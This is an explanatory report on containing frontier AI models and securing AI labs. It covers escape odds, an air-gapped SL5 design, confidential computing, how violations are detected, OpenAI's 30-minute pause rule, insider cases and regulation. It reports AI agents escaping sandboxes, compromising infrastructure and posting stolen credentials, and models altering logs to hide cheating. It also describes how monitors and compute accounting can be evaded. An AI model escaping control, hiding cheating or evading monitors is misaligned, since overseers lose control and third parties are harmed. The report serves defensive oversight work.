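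Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attacks. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates issued since September. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the outer machines, which AISI had intended them to do first.

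Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

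The extra starting access matters less for containment than for attacks from outside, because a model in training already runs on the lab's machines. The lack of defenders matters more, because a lab can watch its sandboxes and shut them down. A sandbox also gives an attacker fewer programs to exploit than a company network full of Windows servers. Zero Energy shows that these models can get through a carefully secured network on their own if nobody intervenes, but it does not measure how often they could escape from a small, closely watched VM.

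### Boundaries that rely on software alone

A software boundary can fail because of an unknown flaw in a program, as OpenAI's package service did, or because someone misconfigures it. Specialists made the configuration errors. Anthropic's partner and Irregular both built test environments professionally, and AISI made its router mistake in a network designed to be hard to attack. Better sandbox software would not have prevented these configuration errors.

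Repetition makes small weaknesses important. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of escaping in any one attempt, and the lab runs *n* attempts that do not affect one another. The chance of at least one escape is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 attempts give about a 10% chance of an escape, and 10,000 attempts give about 63%. Running each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks eleven times would take nearly 10,000 attempts. In July the attempts did affect one another, because agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

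Reducing how often models try to escape greatly lowers the risk of an escape. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If *p* fell by the same factor, the chance of an escape in 10,000 attempts would drop from 63% to about 1%. However, OpenAI measured this on a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about, and a model still in training may not follow instructions as reliably.

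Labs can also use models to find weaknesses first. In a separate experiment, AISI used a frontier model to find a configuration error that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' jobs and data. Exploiting the error took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model found it for less than £150, so a lab could afford to repeat such a search after every important change to a cluster.

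Using a model to test an environment works best when that model is at least as capable as the one the lab wants to contain. During a frontier training run, the new model may become more capable than every model available to test its environment. A clean result also covers only the environment as it was that day. A sandbox that passes every test can become unsafe when someone publishes a new flaw and the lab has not yet installed the fix. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a container by using a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel.

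Current models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in the company's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top tier. A small, well-maintained VM with no network access may be among the harder targets. But GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra completed it every time, so a lab should not assume that a boundary that holds against one model will hold against the next.

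For the most capable models, a lab can physically disconnect the cluster from outside networks, so that a program that takes over a firewall cannot open a connection by changing its rules. The lab would still need VMs and internal network limits, because jobs inside a disconnected cluster can attack one another, the software that scores them, and the stored weights.

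## An air-gapped design for the most capable models

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a research cluster with no connection to outside networks. The design includes a staging area for incoming data and a cap on outgoing traffic, and it also covers buildings, staff and chips. The SL5 Task Force published this first version (0.1) in March 2026. The team thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though being thanked does not imply endorsement.

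Thiergart and colleagues assume that the attacker is a state operation equivalent to about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The operation can take several years, spend up to $1 billion, and use access that its government has built up over decades. Such a state would have most to gain from a lab that is close to automating AI research, and the draft is mainly for labs in that position. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. However, version 0.1 has no measures specifically for such models, so any protection against them comes from defences designed to stop spies.

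According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and labs will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add features. By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that RAND considers feasible within six to 12 months.

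The task force is now working with frontier labs on mock SL5 data centres and plans to measure how an air gap affects researchers' productivity, according to MATS's recruitment page for research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

### Secure buildings and the research network

The outermost layer is the Red Zone, a physically hardened area that contains every machine with a network path to protected information. Its rules come from the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. People enter through two interlocking doors, only one of which can be open at a time. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allow windows only where safety codes require them.

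Computers also give off faint radio signals that a spy with good equipment can interpret, so the zone needs radio shielding. The racks that process protected models need a second shield, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues want this partly because an advanced model might be able to vary its hardware's emissions to send messages.

Researchers cannot work from home under these rules, because their workstations must also be inside a Red Zone. A lab can have an office in San Francisco and a data centre elsewhere, but both must meet the same building standard. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, and they can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

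The computers in the Red Zones make up the SL5 Network, on which staff develop, train and use models internally. The network has no outside connections, but encrypted links may join its sites. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

Whether this counts as an air gap depends on the definition. The network does not exchange data with anyone else's, but the cables between its sites may run through places that outsiders can reach. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called "airgap" an underspecified term, because someone always needs access to manage the machines. OpenAI preferred to describe the properties it wanted, such as systems that can work offline with no route for stealing data.

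If OpenAI's package service had been on an air-gapped network, the agents that took it over in July 2026 would have found no internet connection behind it. But the air gap also prevents a lab from serving the public from the SL5 Network. To sell access to a protected model, the lab would have to put a copy of the weights on connected servers and protect that copy separately. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for this, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components work as specified. RAND says labs could build such centres today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because they have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software would be a serious obstacle to research, where the code changes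 constantly.

### What runs inside a weight enclave

Within the SL5 Network, weight enclaves hold the models that need the most protection. Each lab decides how capable a model must be to go in one. An enclave occupies a single facility and connects to the rest of the network through a controlled boundary. Code can enter through this boundary, and answers can leave at a limited rate.

Work that needs direct access to protected weights has to happen in an enclave. This includes training, fine-tuning, inference and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Staff can write and test new code in the wider network, where the lab can also run less dangerous models. Experiments that AI models write and run should also run there, on physical or virtual machines with limited privileges.

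The enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature showing that nobody has changed it since. This rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher types a few lines, runs them at once and decides what to try next. Every new line would be untested code with access to the weights, and an intruder in the researcher's session could type a command that hid part of the model in the results.

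The ban is likely to be hardest on interpretability researchers, who often need to see one result before they can decide what to ask next. Thiergart and colleagues do not offer them a substitute for interactive work.

RL on programming tasks is also awkward, because the model has to be in the enclave while the unsigned code it writes has to run outside, so every attempt would cross the boundary. If each attempt sent out 50 kilobytes, a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow about 216,000 attempts a day, which may be too few for a large training run.

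### An AI-generated experiment that needs the weights

Suppose a protected model proposes a way to detect when it is about to cheat on a programming test. The plan is to record its internal activity during thousands of attempts and look for a pattern that comes before the cheating. The model runs in the enclave, but its written plan is small enough to cross the boundary easily. In the wider network, a less capable model turns the plan into code and tries it on a small, low-risk model inside a confined virtual machine. The code can run without a full human review because it cannot reach the protected weights.

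The pattern appears in the small model, and the researchers want to look for it in the protected one. The code must enter the enclave to read the protected model's internal activity, but the agent that wrote the code cannot simply move it there.

Engineers first fix the exact version of the code and of every library it uses. They then test it to a standard suited to state attackers, although the draft does not specify how many people must review it or for how long. A careful reviewer would check what the program sends out as well as what it computes, because recordings of internal activity can be enormous and could conceal weights. The reviewer might ask for a short table of scores instead of recordings. An AI reviewer would not be enough on its own, because attackers can write code to mislead it.

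Once the code has passed, the lab signs it. The enclave's processors check the signature before running the program, and the results leave through the rate-limited boundary. Under the draft, each lab decides which actions need two people's consent, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, an employee with the highest level of vetting.

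If the program then crashes because the protected model is larger than the test model, the correction counts as new code and goes through the same steps. If each round takes a day, ten small corrections would take two working weeks. A lab could save time by approving a general tool, such as a program that averages the activity in chosen parts of a model, and letting researchers change only its settings. But if the settings are too flexible, researchers could use the tool to run unreviewed code.

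Approved operations can also be dangerous when combined. One might copy a small part of a table, and another might write numbers to a results file. An attacker who controls the host computer could extract the model piece by piece by alternating the two thousands of times. Thiergart and colleagues suggest making the processor accept operations only in an approved sequence, or merging them into larger units that the lab can check as a whole. Current commercial products do not prevent these attacks.

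### Staff vetting and two-person rules

The draft assigns every position at the lab one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL). All staff fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the checks and obligations increase with each person's access.

| Level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; a standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
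| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees; duty to report travel; formal acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of weights: intensive monitoring; new checks every 13 months; restrictions after they leave the company |

People at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but anyone else, even at SenL-4, needs a continuous escort by someone at SenL-5. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules are hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because every workstation on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. A lab with 500 researchers would have to put nearly all of them at SenL-5, the level meant for custodians, or find a very large number of escorts.

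A company vetting its staff can use only records that it may lawfully obtain, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these are enough to find someone working for a capable intelligence service. Two-person approval makes a lone spy's task harder, but a state with years to prepare might place two people on the same team. The draft therefore leaves open whether labs need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

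AI companies may get some government help. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and it mentioned assistance with personnel vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo had earlier proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

Government involvement could also affect whom labs can employ. Just Security, citing press reports, says administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also question how far a lab can monitor its staff under privacy laws such as those in California and Illinois.

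Research methods would need similar restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting methods from the most capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. They also conclude that some of the measures they describe might take years to prepare.

### Processors that prove what they are running

In an ordinary server, the host processor loads the weights and passes them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing. Anyone who controls the host's operating system can copy the weights as they pass through. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform's operator is responsible for starting the machines correctly and keeping them available, but must never see unencrypted weights or keys.

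The manufacturer gives each processor an identity by building in a secret key that the host cannot read. At startup, the processor measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and signs the result with a protected key. A remote computer can use this signed record, called an attestation, to check that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved firmware.

The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key service that releases the key only to a machine whose integrity has been verified. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that labs could encrypt weights so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them. A thief who copied the file from storage could not then use it.

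Large models run across many processors, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The SL5 draft requires the processors to authenticate one another and encrypt the links between them, so someone who taps a cable can't read the data. The data is decrypted only inside a processor, which encrypts it again before the host can see it.

These protections do not stop an approved program from misusing its access. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not cover application flaws, or network and storage security outside the protected hardware. Encryption also does not restrain a model that is authorized to run on the processor, so the enclave still needs its code checks and limited boundary.

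### Gaps in current hardware

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host processor. This is a weakness because, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, researchers had already found vulnerabilities in confidential computing on host processors. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU itself to enforce memory isolation and code verification, so that the protection holds even if an attacker fully controls the host.

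Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. A state could bribe a technician to open a server, where the chip has to hold data unencrypted while it computes. The draft calls for processors that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response. Until such chips exist, a lab has to rely more on the Red Zone's walls and guards.

Researchers also disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights as encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, cite an earlier analysis and say that access rules protect the memory, not encryption. Their measurements fit this account, since work that stayed within the GPU ran at almost full speed. If they are right, anyone who could read the memory chips directly would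 find usable weights.

Yin and Wang found another gap in servers with several GPUs. A lab can verify each GPU, but attestation does not yet cover the software on the host that manages the switches between them, or that software's routing tables.

Chip makers need years to close gaps like these because they have to design such features into the silicon before production. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to make their requests while a chip is still at the architecture stage and to test a sample before accepting delivery. Labs also need people who can operate the technology. VentureBeat reports a survey of organisations in general, not just AI labs, in which 84% of respondents said they had trouble validating attestations.

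### The measured cost of protected processors

In 2026, teams at Confidential.ai and Phala measured the overhead of confidential computing on Blackwell. Both companies are in the confidential-computing business, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable.

| Work | Hardware | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 16-bit numbers | Eight B200 GPUs | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
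| Training with 8-bit numbers | Eight B200 GPUs | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, tuned software | B200 GPUs | About 1–3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, standard software | One B200 GPU | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B300 GPUs | 13–27% less output | Yin and Wang |

Both teams found that the GPUs calculate about as fast as before but lose time when data moves. In training, the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Training in the 8-bit format slows down more because the format shortens the calculations but not the data exchanges, so the encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of each step.

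For inference, much of the loss occurs because the software is designed to copy data to and from the GPU while other work continues, but confidential computing forces the program to wait for each copy. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. The tuned results in the table also depend on the kind of request. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% when the model gave short answers.

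At these rates, a 90-day training run would take about 100 to 102 days with 16-bit numbers and 112 with 8-bit numbers. But Asad and Grunseid used a single server with eight GPUs, and a frontier run uses many servers. Confidential computing on this hardware blocks the usual direct transfer between a network card and a GPU, so data takes a slower route through the host. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow training, and it could be the largest source of slowdown in a frontier run.

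Faster chips may also suffer a larger relative performance loss. With the same inference software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, because faster GPUs spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, offers 2.5 times as much inference computing per rack as Blackwell, according to VentureBeat. The loss could therefore grow again unless NVIDIA speeds up the protected transfers.

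Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because they could leak protected data. Engineers use these measurements to find out why a training run is slow.

### Training across several sites

Some frontier training may need more power or chips than one site can provide. However, the draft bars weight enclaves at different facilities from connecting directly over a network, so large transfers between them must use encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series.

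They suggest a speculative alternative for RL, in which the sites train separately and exchange drives once a day to combine their changes to the weights. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a training step took about 16 seconds. At that rate, each site would train for more than 5,000 steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the weights would gradually drift apart. RL may tolerate this better than pretraining, because much of the work is generating and scoring attempts, which each site can do alone. But those attempts would come from weights that lacked up to a day of the other sites' progress.

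The alternative is to put the whole run in one facility, which then needs all the power and chips. A lab would have to choose between these options before it picked a location, years before it knew whether anyone had found a safe way to link the sites.

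## How violations are found and stopped

A lab can find many violations by comparing two records that should agree, such as its list of approved jobs and its record of which machines were busy. Which records to compare depends on whether someone has moved work outside the approved environment, run unapproved work inside it, or exceeded the permission given for approved work.

| Violation | Example | Records that could reveal it | What they can miss |
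|---|---|---|---|
| Work moved outside | An engineer fine-tunes a model on a rented machine | Access logs, file transfers, network volume, cloud bills | A run that uses no company files or money |
| Unapproved work inside | A team starts a training run on the lab's cluster without approval | Job register, compared with processor use and host sensors | A small run, or one with a false description |
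| Approved work beyond its permission | An evaluation scans the internal network | Access logs, network connections and host sensors, compared with the terms of the approval | Misuse of a service that the job is allowed to contact |

The job register lists each job with its owner and approval. Host sensors are programs on each machine that record what is running there and whether it has gained new privileges.

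When someone runs an experiment outside the approved environment, the lab's records cover only what happened before and after the run. For example, an engineer might download a training script and a dataset on Friday, then present results on Monday that match no job in the register. Neither fact proves a violation, but together they justify asking where the engineer ran the experiment.

The evaluation in OpenAI's July incident had permission to run and to contact the package service, so its entry in the register would have looked normal. The alert on 27 June came from a tool that detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services respond.

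Combining records can expose behaviour that looks normal in each record alone. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google collects badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication logs in one database. The security team receives a warning if an employee's account logs in from one place while their badge opens a door in another.

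Jobs should not be able to alter the records that describe them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Models may also start unapproved work themselves. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

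### Accounting for processor time

A lab can look for hidden runs by checking whether its records explain all the computing time its cluster could have provided. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 processors. Over a day, it offers:

10,000 × 24 = 240,000 processor-hours

If registered jobs used 221,000 of 240,000 processor-hours and another 15,000 were idle, 4,000 are missing from the records. A hidden run could have used them on 500 processors for eight hours or on 4,000 processors for one hour. There may also be no hidden run, since jobs that crashed without releasing their processors, or repairs that nobody logged, would leave the same gap.

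Whether to investigate the gap depends on how accurate the records usually are. If they are typically off by about 1,000 processor-hours a day in either direction, a gap of 4,000 is four times the typical error, and someone should explain it. But a fine-tuning run on eight processors for ten hours uses only 80 processor-hours, far too few to stand out.

Someone can also hide a large run by spreading it out. At 200 processor-hours a day, the 4,000-processor-hour run would take 20 days. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error over 20 days is about 1,000 × √20, or 4,500 processor-hours, which is more than the whole run.

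Checking each machine separately makes small runs easier to find. A server with eight processors offers 192 processor-hours a day, so 80 unexplained processor-hours would be more than 40% of its daily capacity. The lab needs to measure activity independently of the job scheduler, such as through host sensors or power use, because a hidden run could otherwise be mistaken for idle time.

Reconciliation cannot detect a run registered under a false description. If a researcher registers a job as data cleaning but uses it to train a model, the registered hours still match the hours used. To catch this, the lab has to check what the job did, including which checkpoint it loaded and what it saved.

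An incomplete register also makes it harder to stop work. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack had shut down. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described how staff should respond when a model's behaviour triggers an alert. Automated monitors check the model's actions and any available written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors identifying a concern.

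If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, doubt about whether an alert is real is a reason to stop. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the port sweep, although they could hardly have shown that the alert was false. The new rule would have forced a pause only if the monitors had classed the activity as a likely violation of a critical boundary.

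The two half-hours add up to an hour, which is fast enough to prevent some harms but not others. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first making one of its servers disclose internal data. A pause an hour after that disclosure would have been too late to keep the credentials from other agents, but it would have come more than ten hours before an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

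OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after investigators had established what the agents did, so it is weaker evidence than a test on behaviour that nobody had seen before. The estimate also doesn't cover whether staff would have stopped the run once they were paged.

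False alarms could make the rule hard to follow. Suppose the monitors check one million runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert for one in 100,000. Staff would receive ten false alerts a day and might spend five hours disproving them. If the rate were one in 10,000, they would receive 100 false alerts a day and need up to 50 hours. They would then have to pause many harmless runs or dismiss alerts without a proper investigation.

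Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning have another weakness. Research cited by Fortune (2026), including work by Anthropic scientists, found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Labs therefore still need records of what a model did with its tools.

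### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's rule lets the paged teams end an experiment. The company is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. Other tools it is building would halt all evaluations that share a workload type, agent type or task, so responders would not have to find each copy of a dangerous evaluation by hand.

OpenAI's promised rules on who can stop and restart a run will also cover isolating systems and notifying affected parties. The company is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. These definitions matter because responders had found the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance.

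It makes sense to let one on-call engineer pause a training run alone, but to require several people, including someone outside the project, to approve the restart. A run can usually resume from its last checkpoint, so a mistaken pause mainly wastes time, whereas a mistaken decision to continue may let a model reach another company's systems. The lab should still log and review each pause, because an insider could misuse this power to disrupt a rival team's work.

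The engineer also needs protection from blame. If managers criticise her for every lost hour, she has a reason to dismiss an uncertain alert as false, even when the written rule requires her to pause.

### The theft of Google's AI files

Linwei Ding's case shows how a lab can record a violation but not notice it for many months. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the supercomputers that train and run its AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs.

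According to the US Department of Justice, Ding began uploading Google's files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files this way and that the method helped him avoid immediate detection. During this period, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about either role.

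Google noticed a separate set of uploads that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December.

On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new company. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when Ding was in China.

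Google's records had therefore contained evidence of the first uploads for about 19 months. If Google had searched his history immediately after the December uploads, it would probably have found the first ones three weeks sooner. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, evidence at trial showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement.

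In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stood. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports.

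On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, but the judge said this did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

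Ding is appealing. In October, the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

### Interference with a training project at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The case became widely known in October, after reports spread on social media. ByteDance denied that the damage exceeded $10 million and said its commercial services and large language models were unaffected, according to a BBC report that The Star republished as *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). The company also informed the intern's university and industry bodies.

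ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources. These are ByteDance's allegations, not court findings. Insurance Journal (2024) describes legal action against an intern, and for such a large sum, as unusual in China.

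If the allegations are true, the intern did not need to take anything out of the company to cause harm, so limits on outgoing traffic would not have helped. A reconciliation of processor time might also have missed the problem because the damaged job was registered. The most useful safeguards would be records of who changed the code and when, and a rule that a second person must approve changes to other people's training jobs.

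### Discipline for staff and restrictions on models

A lab can discipline an employee who breaks its rules without committing a crime. Google's employment agreement required Ding to keep confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit and avoid competing business. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime and that prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law. The jury rejected that argument about the trade secrets, but the distinction matters in less serious cases. An engineer who runs a harmless experiment on an unapproved machine has broken a rule, and the lab will usually have to handle the violation itself.

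A lab's response to a violation should depend on what the person did and whether they tried to hide it. Someone who moves a dataset to the wrong cluster by mistake and reports it the same day may need only training and narrower access. Repeated breaches could justify suspending access, and deliberate theft or sabotage could justify dismissal and a report to the police. If a lab dismissed people for honest mistakes, others would be less likely to report theirs, and the security team would lose one of its best sources of information.

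The lab also has to limit further damage while it investigates. It can suspend an employee's access to sensitive files without deciding whether the employee is guilty. Google at first accepted Ding's written promise to delete the files, then cut off his access three weeks later.

After a violation by a model, a lab can stop the model from running and restrict who may use it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and with models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

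### Internal audit

The teams that run a cluster may not notice that their own controls have failed, or may not want to report it. Internal audit is a separate function that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how it could work at a frontier lab. Auditors who found that a senior executive had approved an unsafe exception could report this to the board without going through that executive.

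Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, the systems around them, and the company's decision-making. Rules about approved environments fall mainly under system audits, which cover access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of weights. These audits require less specialist AI knowledge than tests of a model's abilities, and their results stay valid longer because the controls change more slowly than the models. An audit of decision-making would examine whether staff can escalate problems and whether anyone can override a safety decision.

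Auditors could test the rule by choosing jobs at random from the machines' activity records and looking for a valid approval for each one. A sample drawn from the job register would miss unregistered jobs. If 1% of jobs lack approval, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Auditors could also start a harmless unregistered job and measure how long the security team takes to find it.

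An annual audit may be too slow for a frontier lab. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a lab could release three between audits. More frequent audits would take more of the engineers' time, but a lab could run simple checks continuously, such as checking for expired exceptions that are still open, and review its decision-making only in the yearly audit.

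Auditors need technical records to do their job well, but access to these records also makes auditors a possible source of leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, letting them inspect sensitive material only in a controlled room, or limiting how long and how quickly they can read it. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside evaluations and security certificates covered labs' wider organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

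## Enforcement by law, contract and outside audit

Internal auditors can tell a company's board that a team trained a model outside an approved environment, but they cannot force the board to act. A government can compel the board to act if the law allows, and a large customer can refuse to buy. European rules list security measures for the places where a lab keeps its models. California's law and a New York law that will soon take effect mainly require a lab to publish a security plan and follow it. At the federal level in the United States, six companies have made voluntary promises.

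| Instrument | Duty | Who or what it covers | Evidence the lab must produce | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the regulator | 3% of yearly sales |
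| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The framework, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Frontier models of six companies | Reports to the company's own board committee | None |

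Training operations are the individual calculations that produce a model, so California's threshold is ten times the European one.

### Security measures in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most advanced general-purpose models and the infrastructure that holds them. The details are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way, according to *Frontier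 AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026).

A signatory first names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and then adopts measures designed to stop them. Several of these measures apply directly to the development environment. The lab keeps a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and it sets up alerts for any copying to devices it does not manage. It authorises each person and program with access to the weights and reviews the list of those authorised at least every six months. It also sandboxes models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out.

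These measures protect weights wherever they are, but do not require all development work to happen on approved machines. If a researcher copied her lab's newest checkpoint to a rented server, the server would not be in the registry and the copying should trigger an alert. If she fine-tuned an open-weight model there instead, the security measures would probably not apply, because the Code exempts models less capable than a publicly downloadable model.

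A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can also phase in measures as a model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint may get weaker protection than a finished model.

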